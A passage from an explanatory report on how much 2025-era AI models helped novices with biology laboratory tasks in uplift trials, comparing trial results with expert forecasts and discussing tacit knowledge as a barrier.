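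An attacker might also gain more than these participants did. The participants could use the models only during their sessions and were not allowed to study the subject at home. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, where a model might have helped. Hong and colleagues noted that both the models and people's skill in using them were changing, and warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

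An average can also hide how much the most worrying attackers would benefit. OpenAI's specialists worried about resourceful, persistent novices, who would be rare in any ordinary sample. In the trial, researchers found no subgroup that benefited much more than the others, but they could check this only for growing cells, the task at which enough people had succeeded.

The trial does provide a check on expert estimates like the ones Google DeepMind used. Before the results were known, biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) expected 12% of the internet group and more than twice as many of the AI group, 27%, to complete the core tasks. They overestimated how many people would succeed. Google DeepMind's experts may have been more accurate, since they had worked directly with Deep Think and were judging different tasks. Still, the forecasters' error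 is a reason not to treat expert estimates as measurements.

Written tests with novices continue to show larger gains. In another comparison, novices with access to several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4, did significantly better than an internet-only group on nearly all of eight sets of biology problems. Anthropic's planning trial also showed gains. The models of 2025 clearly helped novices with written work, but it is uncertain how much of that advantage lasts in the laboratory.

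### How much does a lack of hands-on skill hold a novice back?

Biologists often say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing. Anthropic used the term for both skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready, and practical advice missing from the official procedure. A chatbot might supply the advice, but a person still has to practise the skills.

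If these skills are a serious barrier, a model that writes excellent instructions may not help a beginner much. OpenAI's specialists held roughly this view, and Google DeepMind listed specialised skills among the obstacles for an attacker. Most experts Anthropic surveyed agreed that tacit knowledge was important. The laboratory trial gives this view some support, since participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

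Some of Anthropic's experts thought the tacit-knowledge barrier was overstated, and the company has leaned towards their view. In 2024 it ran a laboratory pilot with eight participants, some using Claude and others only the internet. Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone in both groups did surprisingly well. The company suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many believe. The pilot was too small, and its procedures too basic, to support a much stronger conclusion.

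The later trial is better evidence for the same point. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find growing cells difficult, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether the cells are healthy. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded within eight weeks. At least for this task, many novices could learn the skill without a teacher or a chatbot.

Assembling DNA proved much harder, partly because participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and materials, and the AI models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Even a beginner with perfect technique could have failed by following this advice. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

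The low completion rate is therefore weaker evidence that manual skill is a barrier than it first appears. Some of the failures came from bad information, which a more accurate model could correct without the user becoming more skilled. Hong and colleagues noted that newer systems built for biology already made significantly fewer errors when analysing sequences. Their trial used general-purpose models from mid-2025, so novices with newer models might get further with DNA assembly, even if they still had to learn the manual techniques from videos.
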